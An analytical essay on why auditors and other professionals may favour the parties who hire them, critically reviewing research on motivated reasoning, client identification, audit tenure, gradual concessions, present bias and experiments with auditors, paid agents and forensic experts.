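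In *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that apparent political bias in how people evaluate information may reflect their prior beliefs rather than what they want to be true. In a typical study, supporters of two parties evaluate information that favours one party or the other, and both groups find the information that favours their own party more convincing. Researchers can randomly assign the information but not party loyalty, and supporters of different parties also differ in their prior beliefs.

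Some well-known evidence of self-serving bias has the same weakness. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students counted fouls in a rough football match between their universities. Each university's students counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other university's students did, but Princeton students, for example, may have expected fair play from a team they knew. The Pennsylvania negotiators were not assigned at random to be union officials or school board members either, so they too may have started with different beliefs.

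The objection does not apply to the accident experiments. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so future plaintiffs and future defendants held, on average, the same beliefs about accidents, lawsuits and judges. Being told to play the plaintiff also told a student nothing about what the judge had decided. The comparison between students who learned their role before reading and those who learned it afterward is stronger still, because students in the same role differed only in whether they knew it as they read.

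Even with random assignment, the treatment itself may give participants information that justifies a different conclusion. Hackenbrack and Nelson's auditors had a sensible reason to be stricter with a high-risk client if they thought such a client was more likely to have misstated its accounts. In Kunda's research on personality, a successful student who learned that introverts tend to succeed likewise had some reason to think she was introverted, whether or not she wanted to be. Kunda's evidence on dating is less open to this objection, because the prospect of a date with someone reveals nothing about that person's character.

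Even the accident experiments do not rule out one rival explanation, coherence-based reasoning. On this view, people who lean towards one conclusion adjust their reading of each piece of evidence until everything fits, and their role gives them the initial lean. Spamann (2024), in a paper on bias in legal roles, prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" or "motivated reasoning" because, as Engel and Glöckner point out, people remain biased after they have given up the role and no longer have any motive to favour that side. Spamann thinks coherence-based reasoning explains this better than motive does.

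The persistence of the bias does not rule out a motive at the start. An auditor who has convinced himself that the debt is sound will not change his mind the day he loses the client. But the objection does cast doubt on whether money is essential to the bias. Bazerman and colleagues themselves note that participants in the accident experiments gained no money from biased judgments, and they attribute the bias to identification with the role. If representing a side is enough to slant a person's reading, reducing the auditor's financial stake will help less than they hoped, unless it also changes which side the auditor identifies with.

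## Familiar clients, gradual concessions and delayed harm

An auditor may spend weeks of every year in a client's offices among people he likes. If he comes to think of himself as one of them, he has taken the client's side much as the students in the accident experiments took theirs, even though nobody told him to.

### Working beside a client

Psychologists call this kind of attachment identification. Herda and Lavelle, in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, define it as how much of an auditor's sense of self comes from feeling at one with the client. An auditor who catches himself thinking "we can't afford to write this debt off" wants the debt to be collectible, for the wholesaler's sake as well as his own.

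Moore and colleagues argue that such attachments form easily. They cite research in which people favoured members of their own group even when the group had almost no basis, and a 1995 study in which even a superficial tie to one side led people to interpret ambiguous information in its favour. Auditors often have closer ties to their clients. Many leave their firms to work for clients, as some left Arthur Andersen for Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 helped to bring Andersen down. The wholesaler's finance director may be the auditor's former boss, and the auditor may himself hope for a job at the wholesaler.

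Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors to measure how strongly they identified with a client. Those who identified more were more likely to give way to the client's preferred position. Experienced auditors and those who identified strongly with their own profession were less likely to give way. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, obtained similar results from 141 auditors at smaller firms in Sweden. Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2017) surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden and report that they were less objective when the client's leaders had an inspiring style, and that identification accounted for part of this.

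Surveys like these don't establish the cause. Auditors may give way because they identify with a client, but an auditor also has good reason to feel attached to an honest, well-run client and to agree with it. Some forms of attachment may even help auditors stay objective. Herda and Lavelle distinguished identification with a client from commitment to it, and found that the two had opposite effects on objectivity. Perhaps a committed auditor feels responsible for the client's long-term welfare, which false accounts do not serve.

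Experiments can separate an auditor's attachment to a client from the client's merits by having every auditor judge the same case. In *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, Bauer gave experienced auditors a stronger or weaker sense of identity with a client that was new to all of them, and reminded some of them of their professional identity. All of them then judged the same ambiguous case. Those with the stronger client identity agreed more with the client, but only when Bauer had not reminded them of their professional identity.

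Bauer's results do not entirely match those of Bamber and Iyer. Reminding auditors of their professional identity made them agree less with the client, but those who identified more strongly with their profession did not agree less than others, even after the reminder. Bauer also ran an experiment with an unambiguous case, but the results were inconclusive, so it remains uncertain whether clear evidence protects an auditor who identifies with the client.

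Bauer (2015) argued in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* that auditors can quickly come to identify strongly with a client. If so, a new auditor may be almost as exposed to bias as one who has served the client for years, and replacing auditors every few years would do less good than its supporters expect.

Auditors may find open pressure easier to resist than attachment to a client, because they can notice the pressure. *Auditors' dilemma: client satisfaction turns a discerning mind to mush*, from the Smith School of Business, describes an experiment in which highly experienced auditors proposed corrections to a client's accounts while the client was discussing a merger. In one version, managers asked them to consider the corrections in light of the merger. In another, managers told them to waive any more changes and linked the auditors' future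 engagement to the success of the talks. According to Newswise, pressure reduced the corrections auditors proposed until they felt their independence was at stake, and then they pushed back. An auditor who sees the matter as the client does may never feel that threat.

All these studies measure whether auditors agree with a client, but an auditor can agree without believing the client is right. For example, an auditor who likes the finance director might accept the full $2 million merely to avoid spoiling a friendship.

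### Long relationships and the quality of audits

If attachment grew with time and did serious harm, audits should get worse the longer an audit firm keeps a client. But a long-serving auditor also learns things a newcomer would miss. He may know that the retail chain always pays late after Christmas, or that one warehouse manager's stock counts are unreliable. Researchers have therefore looked for the net effect of tenure, the number of years an audit firm has served a client. They cannot observe the correct figures, so they rely on signs of poor auditing, such as accounts a company later had to correct.

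Most of this research favours long tenure. *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) reviews earlier studies that associate short tenure with more corrected accounts, more fraud and fewer warnings before a bankruptcy. *Auditor tenure, investor protection and accounting quality* (2021), which covers 77,855 company-years in 36 countries, also found better accounting where tenure was longer. *Examining the impact of audit firm characteristics on audit quality*, a meta-analysis of 150 studies, found the opposite, but it describes its variable as tenure "in the industry", which may not mean years with one client.

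The main problem is that companies do not keep or change their auditors at random, and combining more studies cannot solve it. A company with bad accounts is more likely to quarrel with its auditor and replace him. Short relationships will therefore be associated with bad accounts even if a new auditor is as good as a long-serving one.

Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, show that long and short audit relationships differ from the start, before tenure can have had any effect. When they compare each pair of client and audit firm only with itself in other years, they find no evidence that audit quality changes with tenure. This is the strongest recent evidence against both the claim that quality falls with tenure and the claim that it rises, because the comparison removes the fixed differences between clients that could have produced either result.

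Singer and Zhang used a different method and found that long tenure does harm. They studied companies that had misstated their accounts, measured the auditor's tenure up to the year the misstatement began, and counted how many annual reports it affected. The misstatement therefore could not have affected the tenure they measured. Compared with misstatements under auditors with medium tenure, those under auditors with short tenure were about 9.4 percent shorter, and those under auditors with long tenure were 6.4 percent longer. For a misstatement that would otherwise last two years, 6.4 percent is less than seven weeks. The effect appeared only in the first ten years of tenure, when each additional year lengthened a misstatement by about 2 percent.

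Singer and Zhang ran a further test on Andersen's former clients, which had to find new auditors when the firm collapsed in 2002, whether or not they had wanted to change. Among companies with misstatements that had begun in 2000 or 2001, former Andersen clients stopped misstating sooner than similar companies that kept their auditors. But auditors who took over from Andersen just after the Enron scandal had unusually good reason to distrust the old files and probably searched them harder than they would have after an ordinary change, so a new auditor's fresh view may not fully explain the difference. Singer and Zhang also acknowledge that they studied only companies that corrected their accounts, and that they could not tell whether the company, the auditor or a regulator had started the correction.

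The Andersen episode also complicates the evidence in favour of long relationships between auditors and clients. *Research Insights*, published by the International Federation of Accountants, summarises a 2015 study of one large firm's internal reviews of 265 American audits. Audits were worst in a client's first year. But 80 percent of the first-year clients had come from Andersen, and when the researchers removed them, first-year audits were no worse than the rest.

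In the same reviews, the quality of audits of publicly traded companies rose slowly with tenure. For private companies, quality improved soon after the first year but fell back to the first-year level after a very long relationship. The researchers suggest that scrutiny from markets and regulators kept up the quality of public company audits. Familiarity may therefore do more harm where fewer outsiders are watching. However, the firm had picked many of these audits for review because they were risky, so they do not represent its clients as a whole.

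Familiarity develops between people, so studies of individual partners test the psychological claim more closely than studies of audit firms. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used regulators' data for 2008 to 2014. The sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, they found no evidence that audit quality declined while a partner stayed with a client, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. American law requires the lead partner to leave a client after five years, so these data cannot rule out a decline after ten. Audit firms also had the next partner "shadow" the current one, which may have made the new partner less of a stranger to the client.

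Attachment to a client could still bias auditors even if studies find no change in audit quality with tenure. Growing knowledge of the client may improve audits about as much as growing attachment damages them. Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, find in an estimated model of the audit market that longer tenure makes audits better and cheaper to produce, so the benefit from knowledge could be substantial. Alternatively, attachment may form within weeks, as Bauer suggests, and then stay much the same. Comparing an auditor's third year with his eighth would then miss the bias, because he would identify with the client about equally in both. Tenure studies are therefore evidence against a bias that keeps growing, but they cannot show that familiar auditors are impartial.

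### One concession at a time

Auditors do not have to like a client more each year for their standards to slip. Moore and colleagues describe a process they call moral seduction, in which pressures build up so gradually that professionals do not realise how far they have been drawn in. They offer it as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and illustrate it with a sequence of four years:

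1. The client uses an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow, and the auditor does not insist on a change.
2. The client goes slightly past the edge. The auditor feels a need to justify last year's decision and looks away.
3. The auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, because objecting would mean admitting the errors of the past two years. He hopes that the client will put things right before the next audit.
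4. Auditor and client work together to hide what they have done.

This sequence results from escalation of commitment, which means continuing a course of action partly to justify having started it. Suppose the auditor accepted the chain's debt at full value when it was five months overdue. At seven months he could still demand a write-down, but the finance director will ask what has changed. If the auditor cites facts he already had last year, he is criticizing his own work. It is easier for him to say that five months was acceptable and seven is not much worse.

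An auditor who has no wish to defend himself can also miss a slow decline in a client's practices. Bazerman and colleagues wrote that auditors may unknowingly adapt to small imperfections in those practices. Suppose an auditor questions any estimate that is more than 5 percent above last year's, and that the correct figure never changes. A client who raises the estimate by 4 percent a year will never prompt a question, yet after five years the estimate will be 22 percent too high. The auditor would have questioned a single increase of 22 percent. His mistake is to compare the estimate with last year's figure instead of with the evidence.

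Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested this kind of adaptation in four laboratory studies, reported in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. Participants monitored other people's behaviour, for example by accepting or rejecting their estimates of the money in a jar. Participants were less likely to object when the estimates got worse gradually than when they got much worse in one step. Gino and Bazerman attribute at least part of the difference to a failure to notice slow change.

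That result supports adaptation better than it supports the whole four-year sequence. Someone who has not noticed a change has nothing to justify, but the auditor in the second year has noticed enough to look away. By the fourth year he is knowingly hiding false accounts, which is deliberate misreporting. Moral seduction therefore explains how an honest person might become dishonest, but only its early stages describe unconscious bias.

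The Enron case is also not clear evidence of auditors failing to notice a problem, because someone at Andersen saw one and said so. Moore and colleagues report that the firm's top management overruled recommendations on the Enron account from its Professional Standards Group, an internal group of experts whose job was to hold auditors to high standards. The managers may have sincerely believed the experts were too cautious, but in that case the bias lay in how they judged an explicit warning. Waste Management, another Andersen client, overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and regulators found that the auditors had conspired to hide accurate figures from the public.

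Moore and colleagues also argue that people who have already made concessions become more willing to gamble. Admitting them means a certain loss of income and standing, while keeping quiet means only a chance of a larger loss. Psychologists have found that people facing a sure loss often prefer to take the risk. If an auditor would certainly lose 100 by correcting the accounts, and had an even chance of losing 200 or nothing by staying silent, the average loss would be the same, but many people would stay silent. An auditor could take this gamble even with an accurate view of the accounts.

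Neither adaptation nor escalation depends much on who pays. A government-appointed auditor who returned to the same company each year would also see last year's figure and have last year's decision to defend. The client's power matters because it gives the auditor more to lose by refusing early, when he has the fewest concessions to admit.

### A cost today and a penalty in three years

Refusing a client hurts an auditor at once, while any penalty for approving a false figure usually comes years later. Economists call it present bias when people give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits over all later ones. A common formula values a loss *L* that arrives after *t* years as

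*β* × *δ*^*t* × *L*

for any *t* above zero, while an immediate loss keeps its full value. Here *δ* (delta) is the ordinary yearly discount. At 0.95, a loss one year away counts for 95 percent of the same loss now, and each further year takes off another 5 percent of what is left. The other factor, *β* (beta), is the present bias. It applies once to everything that is not immediate, whether it lies a month or ten years ahead, and someone without present bias has a *β* of 1.

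Suppose that refusing the wholesaler's figure costs the auditor 100 now. Approving it costs nothing now but carries an even chance of a loss of 400 in three years. The expected penalty is half of 400, or 200. With *δ* at 0.95 and no present bias, the auditor values it today at

0.95³ × 200 ≈ 171

and refuses, because losing 100 is better than losing 171. If his *β* is 0.5, the delayed loss counts for only about 86, and he approves.

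Ordinary discounting could hardly have produced this result by itself. Without present bias, the penalty would have to lie more than 13 years away before it counted for less than 100. Present bias also makes the auditor go back on his own plans. If he thinks about the problem a year in advance, both costs lie in the future and *β* shrinks both:

| When he considers it | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | What he prefers |
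|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the audit | 47.5 | 81 | Refuse |
| On the day | 100 | 86 | Approve |

An auditor like this can sincerely say in advance that he would stand up to a client. Moore and colleagues quote Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' institute, telling the SEC in 2000 that accountants "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". They treat such statements as weak evidence of objectivity. Present bias is one reason to do so, because a person may be honest about his intentions but wrong about what he will do when the loss to himself becomes immediate.

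Earlier concessions make refusal harder. An auditor with a milder present bias, a *β* of 0.7, counts the delayed loss as about 120, so he refuses when refusal costs 100. But if he approved a similar figure last year, refusing now may also mean admitting that mistake. If the admission adds 50 to the cost of refusal, the total is 150 and he approves. This assumes that the penalty stays the same, although two years of false accounts may well bring a larger one. If the penalty were 600 instead of 400, he would count the delayed loss as 180 and refuse.

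With the original figures, the auditor changes his mind only if *β* is below about 0.58, which is a strong present bias. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, gathered 220 estimates from 28 articles and found that people are present-biased on average, but that the average *β* for money was close to 1. At a *β* of 0.95, the auditor would still value the delayed loss at 163 and would comfortably refuse. Losing a client also involves a quarrel with people he knows, so the estimates for money may understate how strongly he wants to put it off. Even so, a present bias of ordinary size would change only decisions that were already close.

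### Investors whom nobody can name

The harm from a false report may seem remote partly because it is delayed, and partly because investors are "statistical" victims, who according to Bazerman and colleagues arouse less concern than known ones. If the wholesaler has 50,000 shareholders and its accounts overstate the debt by $1.5 million, the overstatement averages $30 per shareholder, spread over people the auditor will never meet.

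Researchers have mostly studied the preference for identified victims through donations to charity. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more to a named, needy child than to a cause described with statistics. The effect has not held up well. In *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, Lee and Feeley (2016) combined the available studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's responses. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed that research and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They also repeated parts of the 2007 work with hypothetical donations and found no support for the effect.

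These results weaken the argument that investors count for less merely because they are anonymous. But a donor chooses between strangers, one of whom has a name and a photograph, while an auditor may have had lunch with the finance director for six years. The auditor may favour the director because they are friends, because the director can end the contract, or because the director stands to lose far more than any single investor. All three explanations hold without the identifiable-victim effect, and the first is a form of identification with the client.

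### Undervaluing harm and misreading the evidence

Discounting describes how people act on their beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. The auditor with a *β* of 0.5 may know that the chain is failing and that approval carries an even chance of disaster, but sign because the disaster is three years away. An auditor who gives little weight to investors he has never met may also judge the accounts correctly. If either signs a clean opinion against his own judgment, he is misreporting deliberately.

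An auditor with no present bias might sign the same report because he has misjudged the risk. With the figures above, he would approve if he put the chance of the loss below about 29 percent, when it is actually 50. Asking each auditor for a private estimate of the debt's value, with a reward for accuracy, could distinguish them, because the present-biased auditor would give the right figure and the one who misjudged the risk would give an inflated one.

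The two auditors would also respond differently to a threat. Raising the loss from 400 to about 467 would make the present-biased auditor refuse. An auditor without present bias who had convinced himself that the risk was only 5 percent would refuse only if the loss exceeded 2,300. Bazerman and colleagues do not separate these cases when they write that the bias is unintentional and also that delayed, uncertain sanctions will seem remote. If the problem is that sanctions seem remote, a quicker penalty should help even when the auditor judges the accounts accurately.

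Discounting can still contribute to unconscious bias if it influences what an auditor wants to believe. He would prefer the debt to be good because refusing would hurt him now, while the penalty for approving would come later. That preference could affect which questions he asks about the missed instalments and the bank's letter. He might also never stop to estimate the chance of a lawsuit. In either case, the error in his belief comes from motivated reasoning or inattention, and the formula only helps explain why he had such a strong reason to prefer one answer.

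## Experiments that vary who hired the professional

In the accident experiments, rewards for accurate private guesses helped show that people believed their own biased figures. Two of the three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) used the same kind of test. The other had no private estimate, but its participants were real auditors.

### Auditors working for a company or for an investor

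The 139 auditors all worked for one of the Big Four, the four largest accounting firms. On average they were 29 years old and had five years' experience. They read five short cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one case, a chain of sports shops sold 12,000 lifetime memberships at $70 each, along with shorter ones, and counted all the fees as this year's income, although lifetime members would keep receiving discounts. In another, a company paid $200 million for a football team that lost money every year and owed $12 million more than it owned. The company recorded the $212 million difference as goodwill, an asset for the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the separate parts.

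Half the auditors read that they were working for the company as its external auditor. The other half read that a mutual fund thinking of investing in the company had hired them to appraise its accounts. Everyone then said whether they accepted the company's accounting and what they thought the correct figures were.

Nine auditors asked the researchers to leave out their answers. Among the rest, those working for the company approved its accounting in 29 percent of cases, and those working for the investor in 21 percent. Each auditor judged five cases, so the gap amounts to about two extra approvals for every five auditors. The p-value was .037, which means that if it made no difference who had hired the auditor, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 4 of every 100 such experiments. This is reasonable evidence that a gap exists, but the answers varied so widely that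 its true size could plausibly be anything from half a percentage point to 15 points.

The auditors' own figures were also more favourable to the company when they worked for it, but Moore and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant. Their statistics are inconsistent. They give an F of 4.07, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and a p-value of .081. With this many participants, an F of 4.07 gives a p-value of .046, just below the usual threshold of .05. The published averages and standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary) imply an F of about 3.4 and a p-value of about .07, so the difference probably was not significant and the error is probably in the published F.

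The researchers also tested the idea that auditors are more prone to bias when they only have to approve somebody else's figure. Half the auditors worked out the correct accounting before judging the company's version, and the other half judged the company's version first. The order made no significant difference, whoever had hired the auditors. The test is weak, because an auditor could perhaps have read both questions before answering either, but its result does not support the "approval" argument of 2002.

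A more serious limitation is that the experiment had no neutral group, such as auditors working for a regulator. An investor who may lose money on a share has more to fear from inflated accounts than from understated ones, so the auditors working for the fund may have been too strict. The gap between the groups suggests that at least one of them was biased, but it doesn't show which one.

The two groups' cases also differed in more than the employer. In two of the five, the investor's auditors read that the fund wanted an "objective" appraisal, which may have widened the gap, and the company's auditors did not see that word. The printed questions, however, address the reader as the company's external auditor. If the investor's auditors saw that wording too, it would have narrowed the gap. In one case the company wanted to write off $540 million at once, which lowered its profit for the year,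 so auditors who approved agreed with the client but did not help it look richer.

These auditors had unusual reasons to be strict. They had recently joined the firm from Arthur Andersen, after a court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. They had also just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They rejected the company's accounting nearly three quarters of the time, whereas the great majority of real audits end in a clean opinion. Moore and colleagues find it striking that the employer still affected the auditors' judgments. The effect may be larger when an auditor has a real client to lose. But these auditors did not face a real lawsuit either, and the researchers consider the lack of any threat of punishment perhaps the most serious obstacle to applying their results outside the laboratory.

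Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had publicised this experiment in 2002, in their *Harvard Business Review* article "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits". Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* reported their claim that auditors working for the client were 30 percent more likely to find that its figures complied with accounting rules. The percentages published in 2010, 29 and 21, make it about 38 percent more likely, so the earlier claim did not exaggerate. But a reader could easily mistake "30 percent more likely" for a gap of 30 percentage points, when the gap was 8. Accounting Today also described the comparison group as working for a company that did business with the client, whereas the published cases mention only mutual funds.

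### Private figures and a reward for accuracy

For their second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. They worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The buyer and seller bargained over E-Settle, a company that settles disputes online. E-Settle's value was open to argument. It had earned $2 million in 2000, when similar companies sold for about seven times their yearly earnings, which suggests a price of $14 million. By early 2001 the average had fallen to four times earnings, which suggests $8 million. But the most recent sale in the file, from April 2001, was at eight times earnings, which suggests $16 million. Eight professors of accounting and finance put the value at $14 million.

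All four participants read the same file. The buyer and the seller each announced a valuation, and their agents either endorsed it or suggested changes. The agents also advised on the most the buyer should consider paying and the least the seller should consider accepting. Each agent then had to give the researchers a valuation that was as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the professors' figure. Their clients never saw these valuations.

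The third experiment used the same procedure with another 112 people. The table gives the average valuations in millions of dollars.

| | Buyer's side | Seller's side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' public valuations, second experiment | 12.3 | 21.4 | 9.1 |
| Agents' private valuations, second experiment | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| Agents' private valuations, third experiment | 11.3 | 16.5 | 5.2 |

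In the second experiment, the average private valuation on each side was too far from the professors' $14 million to earn the bonus. In the third, both averages were close enough. The combined average of the two sides was close to the professors' figure in both experiments, at $13.7 million in one and $13.9 million in the other. The agents' errors largely cancelled out because the two sides represented opposite interests, whereas investors in an audit have no second auditor biased in their favor.

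The gap among these agents was about 1.2 standard deviations in the second experiment and 1.0 in the third, compared with about 0.4 for the professional auditors' approvals. Training may have reduced the auditors' bias. The agents were probably also more biased because they first had to help one side get a better price, and only then had to be impartial. Moore and colleagues think that auditors play a similar double role, since an audit firm wins clients by stressing how helpful it can be. But an auditor reading a client's file is supposed to be neutral from the start, so the smaller gap is probably the better guide to auditing.

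### Pay, closeness and the client's own figure

Moore and colleagues expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased. In the second experiment, some agents received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every million dollars by which the price moved in their client's favour. The rest received $3 plus up to $10 of "future business", which the client could award after the negotiation. The form of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations, and even agents on a fixed fee gave valuations that favoured their clients. Moore and colleagues attribute the bias in the agents' beliefs to being accountable to someone whose wishes they knew.

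Like the accident experiments, this result weakens the case that the client's money in particular causes the bias. But the 56 agents were split among six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect of pay. A few dollars is also a much weaker incentive than keeping an account on which a partner's career depends.

The agents who hoped for future business, who most resemble an auditor who wants to keep a client, endorsed their client's valuation least often. Only 17 percent did so without reservation, compared with 50 percent of those on a fixed fee and 52 percent of those paid by results. But two thirds of the changes they suggested were towards a more extreme valuation, such as a higher price for a seller, so their low rate of endorsement does not show independence. About 56 percent of them urged their client to be more demanding,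 compared with 28 percent of those on a fixed fee. Many may have tried to earn future business by being more partisan than the client. The difference in endorsements is also less certain than Moore and colleagues suggest. They report a chi-squared statistic of 4.89 with a p-value below .05, but with three groups the correct p-value is about .087. However, they also report a regression in which pay had a significant effect on endorsement.

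Personal closeness did not significantly increase bias either. In the third experiment, every agent received a fixed $9. Some never met their client, some sat beside the client but only exchanged papers, and some first spent a few minutes talking with the client about their home towns and hobbies. Agents who never met their client leaned $1.4 million towards the client's side on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but the p-value was .11. A larger study might find that contact matters. We also can't infer much from a few minutes of conversation about an auditor who has worked with the same finance director for years.

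The gap could also come from anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have already seen. Sellers' agents had just read a high valuation and buyers' agents a low one, and the agents' private figures were strongly correlated with their clients' valuations. Moore and colleagues adjusted for those valuations and still found a significant gap between the two sides, so this anchor is unlikely to explain all of it. But the agents had also given their own figures in their advice, and may have stuck to them to be consistent. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure even more strongly.

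That is a fair reason to expect auditors to behave similarly. But anchoring, consistency and gradual concessions to a client depend little on who pays the fee, so any part of the gap they explain would remain if someone else paid.

The reward for accuracy was also small, at $3, or $6 for agents who bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors'. Agents who didn't think this was worth the effort might have repeated their public valuation without reconsidering it. The private valuations are good evidence that agents were not exaggerating for gain, but weaker evidence that they had tried hard to be impartial and failed.

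### Forensic experts who scored the same files

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assess people for the courts. The prosecution or the defence may hire them, but their professional codes require them to be objective either way. Researchers studying real cases have found that experts' opinions tended to favour the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that such studies cannot show why. Working for one side may change an expert's opinion, or lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them.

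In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues studied experts whom lawyers had not chosen. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers had offered 118 experienced experts a two-day workshop on tests for evaluating sexually violent offenders, in return for paid consultation. The experts therefore had good reason to think the job was genuine, unlike the auditors, who knew their cases were hypothetical.

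Each expert scored four offenders on two widely used instruments for assessing risk. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that experts who believed they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than did those who believed they were working for the defence. It calls the effect dramatic and much larger on the more subjective instrument. This is consistent with the view that ambiguity gives bias more room. It is also consistent with experts knowingly shading their scores where nobody could prove them wrong, since they were scoring for a supposed employer and not in private for a reward.

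The experts might also have sincerely believed their scores. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* attributes such bias partly to team feeling and selective attention to evidence. Team feeling resembles an auditor's identification with a client, and selective attention resembles motivated reasoning.

Court cases differ from audits mainly in having two openly opposed sides. An expert may expect the other side to produce its own expert, and may think a little partisanship does no harm. This could make the gap larger than it would be among auditors. But Murrie and colleagues removed a source of bias that remains in client-paid audits. A company can look for an auditor who already tends to see things its way, and any bias from that choice would add to the influence of working for the company.

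### Fear of a lawsuit and pressure from colleagues

Auditors may also fear the consequences of being too lenient. Blay (2005), in *Independence Threats, Litigation Risk, and the Auditor's Decision Process*, studied this fear alongside the opposing fear of losing a client. His participants, 48 audit managers, had to decide whether to warn readers that a company might not survive. They used a website that recorded what information they gathered and how they evaluated it.

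Managers facing a high risk of losing the client read the information as pointing more towards the company's survival, and were more likely to suggest a report without a warning. Those facing a high risk of litigation read it as pointing more towards failure, and were more likely to suggest a warning. Once Blay accounted for how managers read the information, the two risks had no further detectable effect on their choice of report. He concludes that motivated reasoning had changed how the managers read the evidence, and that they probably did not knowingly choose a convenient report.

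This is better evidence about auditors' beliefs than their choice of report alone. But, as with Hackenbrack and Nelson's auditors, a manager could have knowingly described the evidence to suit the client. With only 48 people, Blay could easily have missed a modest direct effect of either risk on the report.

Even so, his results are a problem for the argument that threats of punishment cannot correct a bias the auditor does not notice. If fear of a lawsuit can change how an auditor reads the evidence, the threat of a penalty can affect an unconscious bias without the auditor noticing. But that fear pushes the auditor towards severity rather than accuracy. The two fears would produce an impartial reading only if they were equally strong, and Moore and colleagues doubt that real incentives balance in this way.

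An auditor also belongs to an audit team, a firm and a profession, and may want to keep their respect. Moore and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which auditors who felt accountable to colleagues in their own firm were less likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to the client. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, a 2000 working paper that he published in revised form in 2002, King argued that such ties could neutralise the bias described by Bazerman and his co-authors.

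King paired students as managers and auditors, though the instructions avoided those words. In each round, the manager took about 48, 70 or 88 percent of an investor's money. At the same time, the auditor chose how much theft to expect. Auditors who expected more theft paid for a more expensive audit, which was more likely to catch the manager. If the auditor trusted the manager and the manager took the least, the auditor earned about 22 points on average and the manager about 47. If the manager took the most instead, the manager earned about 66 on average and the auditor lost about 4. Auditors did not learn what their managers had taken until after 18 or 19 rounds.

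In some pairs, the manager could build trust cheaply. The pair first played five rounds for a flat fee, after which the auditor saw how the manager had behaved. In later rounds the manager could also send a message promising to take the least, but did not have to keep the promise. Separately, King made some of the auditors into a team by having them introduce themselves, wear name tags, choose a team name and work through a quiz together. They also knew that he would show the group the name of whoever had the highest damages at the end.

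| Setting | Auditors who trusted | Managers who took the least | Managers who took the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises, no team | 42% | 24% | 46% |
| Promises only | 68% | 24% | 62% |
| Team only | 31% | 41% | 34% |
| Promises and team | 48% | 25% | 51% |

Auditors trusted managers in 42 percent of all choices without promises and 68 percent with them, and managers exploited this trust by more often taking as much as they could. When there were promises but the auditors were also on a team, they trusted in 48 percent of choices, which was not significantly different from 42 percent. King concludes that group pressure neutralised the bias, and that Bazerman and colleagues' claim that impartiality is impossible needs revision.

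This is evidence that colleagues can counteract a client's influence, but "neutralised" is too strong. King counted as bias only trust above the 42 percent rate in the basic setting, where auditors already trusted managers far more often than managers deserved. With promises and a team, auditors trusted 48 percent of the time, while managers took the least only 25 percent of the time. With a team but no promises, auditors trusted less often than managers deserved. Group pressure made auditors more severe, much as the fear of litigation did in Blay's experiment, but not reliably more accurate.

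It is also unclear which part of the team treatment worked, because King combined friendly contact with the prospect of public embarrassment. He analysed about 200 choices in each setting as if they were independent, although they came from only 11 pairs. He notes that an analysis by individual gave the same pattern with less statistical certainty.

The game also does not closely match the argument it was meant to test. The auditors had the same employer and the same fee in every setting, so King did not vary who hired them. They also had no ambiguous file to interpret, and they lost money by trusting a manager who took the most. Their mistake was to believe a nonbinding promise, which is closer to gullibility than to self-serving bias.

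### Do professionals notice their own bias?

Moore and colleagues asked their agents how much their role had influenced their private valuation. In the second experiment, agents rated this influence at 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, so they did not think of themselves as impartial. But their estimates in dollars were small. Sellers' agents estimated that their role had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents that it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, which together make up about 13 percent of the gap between the two sides. In the third experiment, agents estimated $1.14 million and $0.61 million, about a third of the gap.

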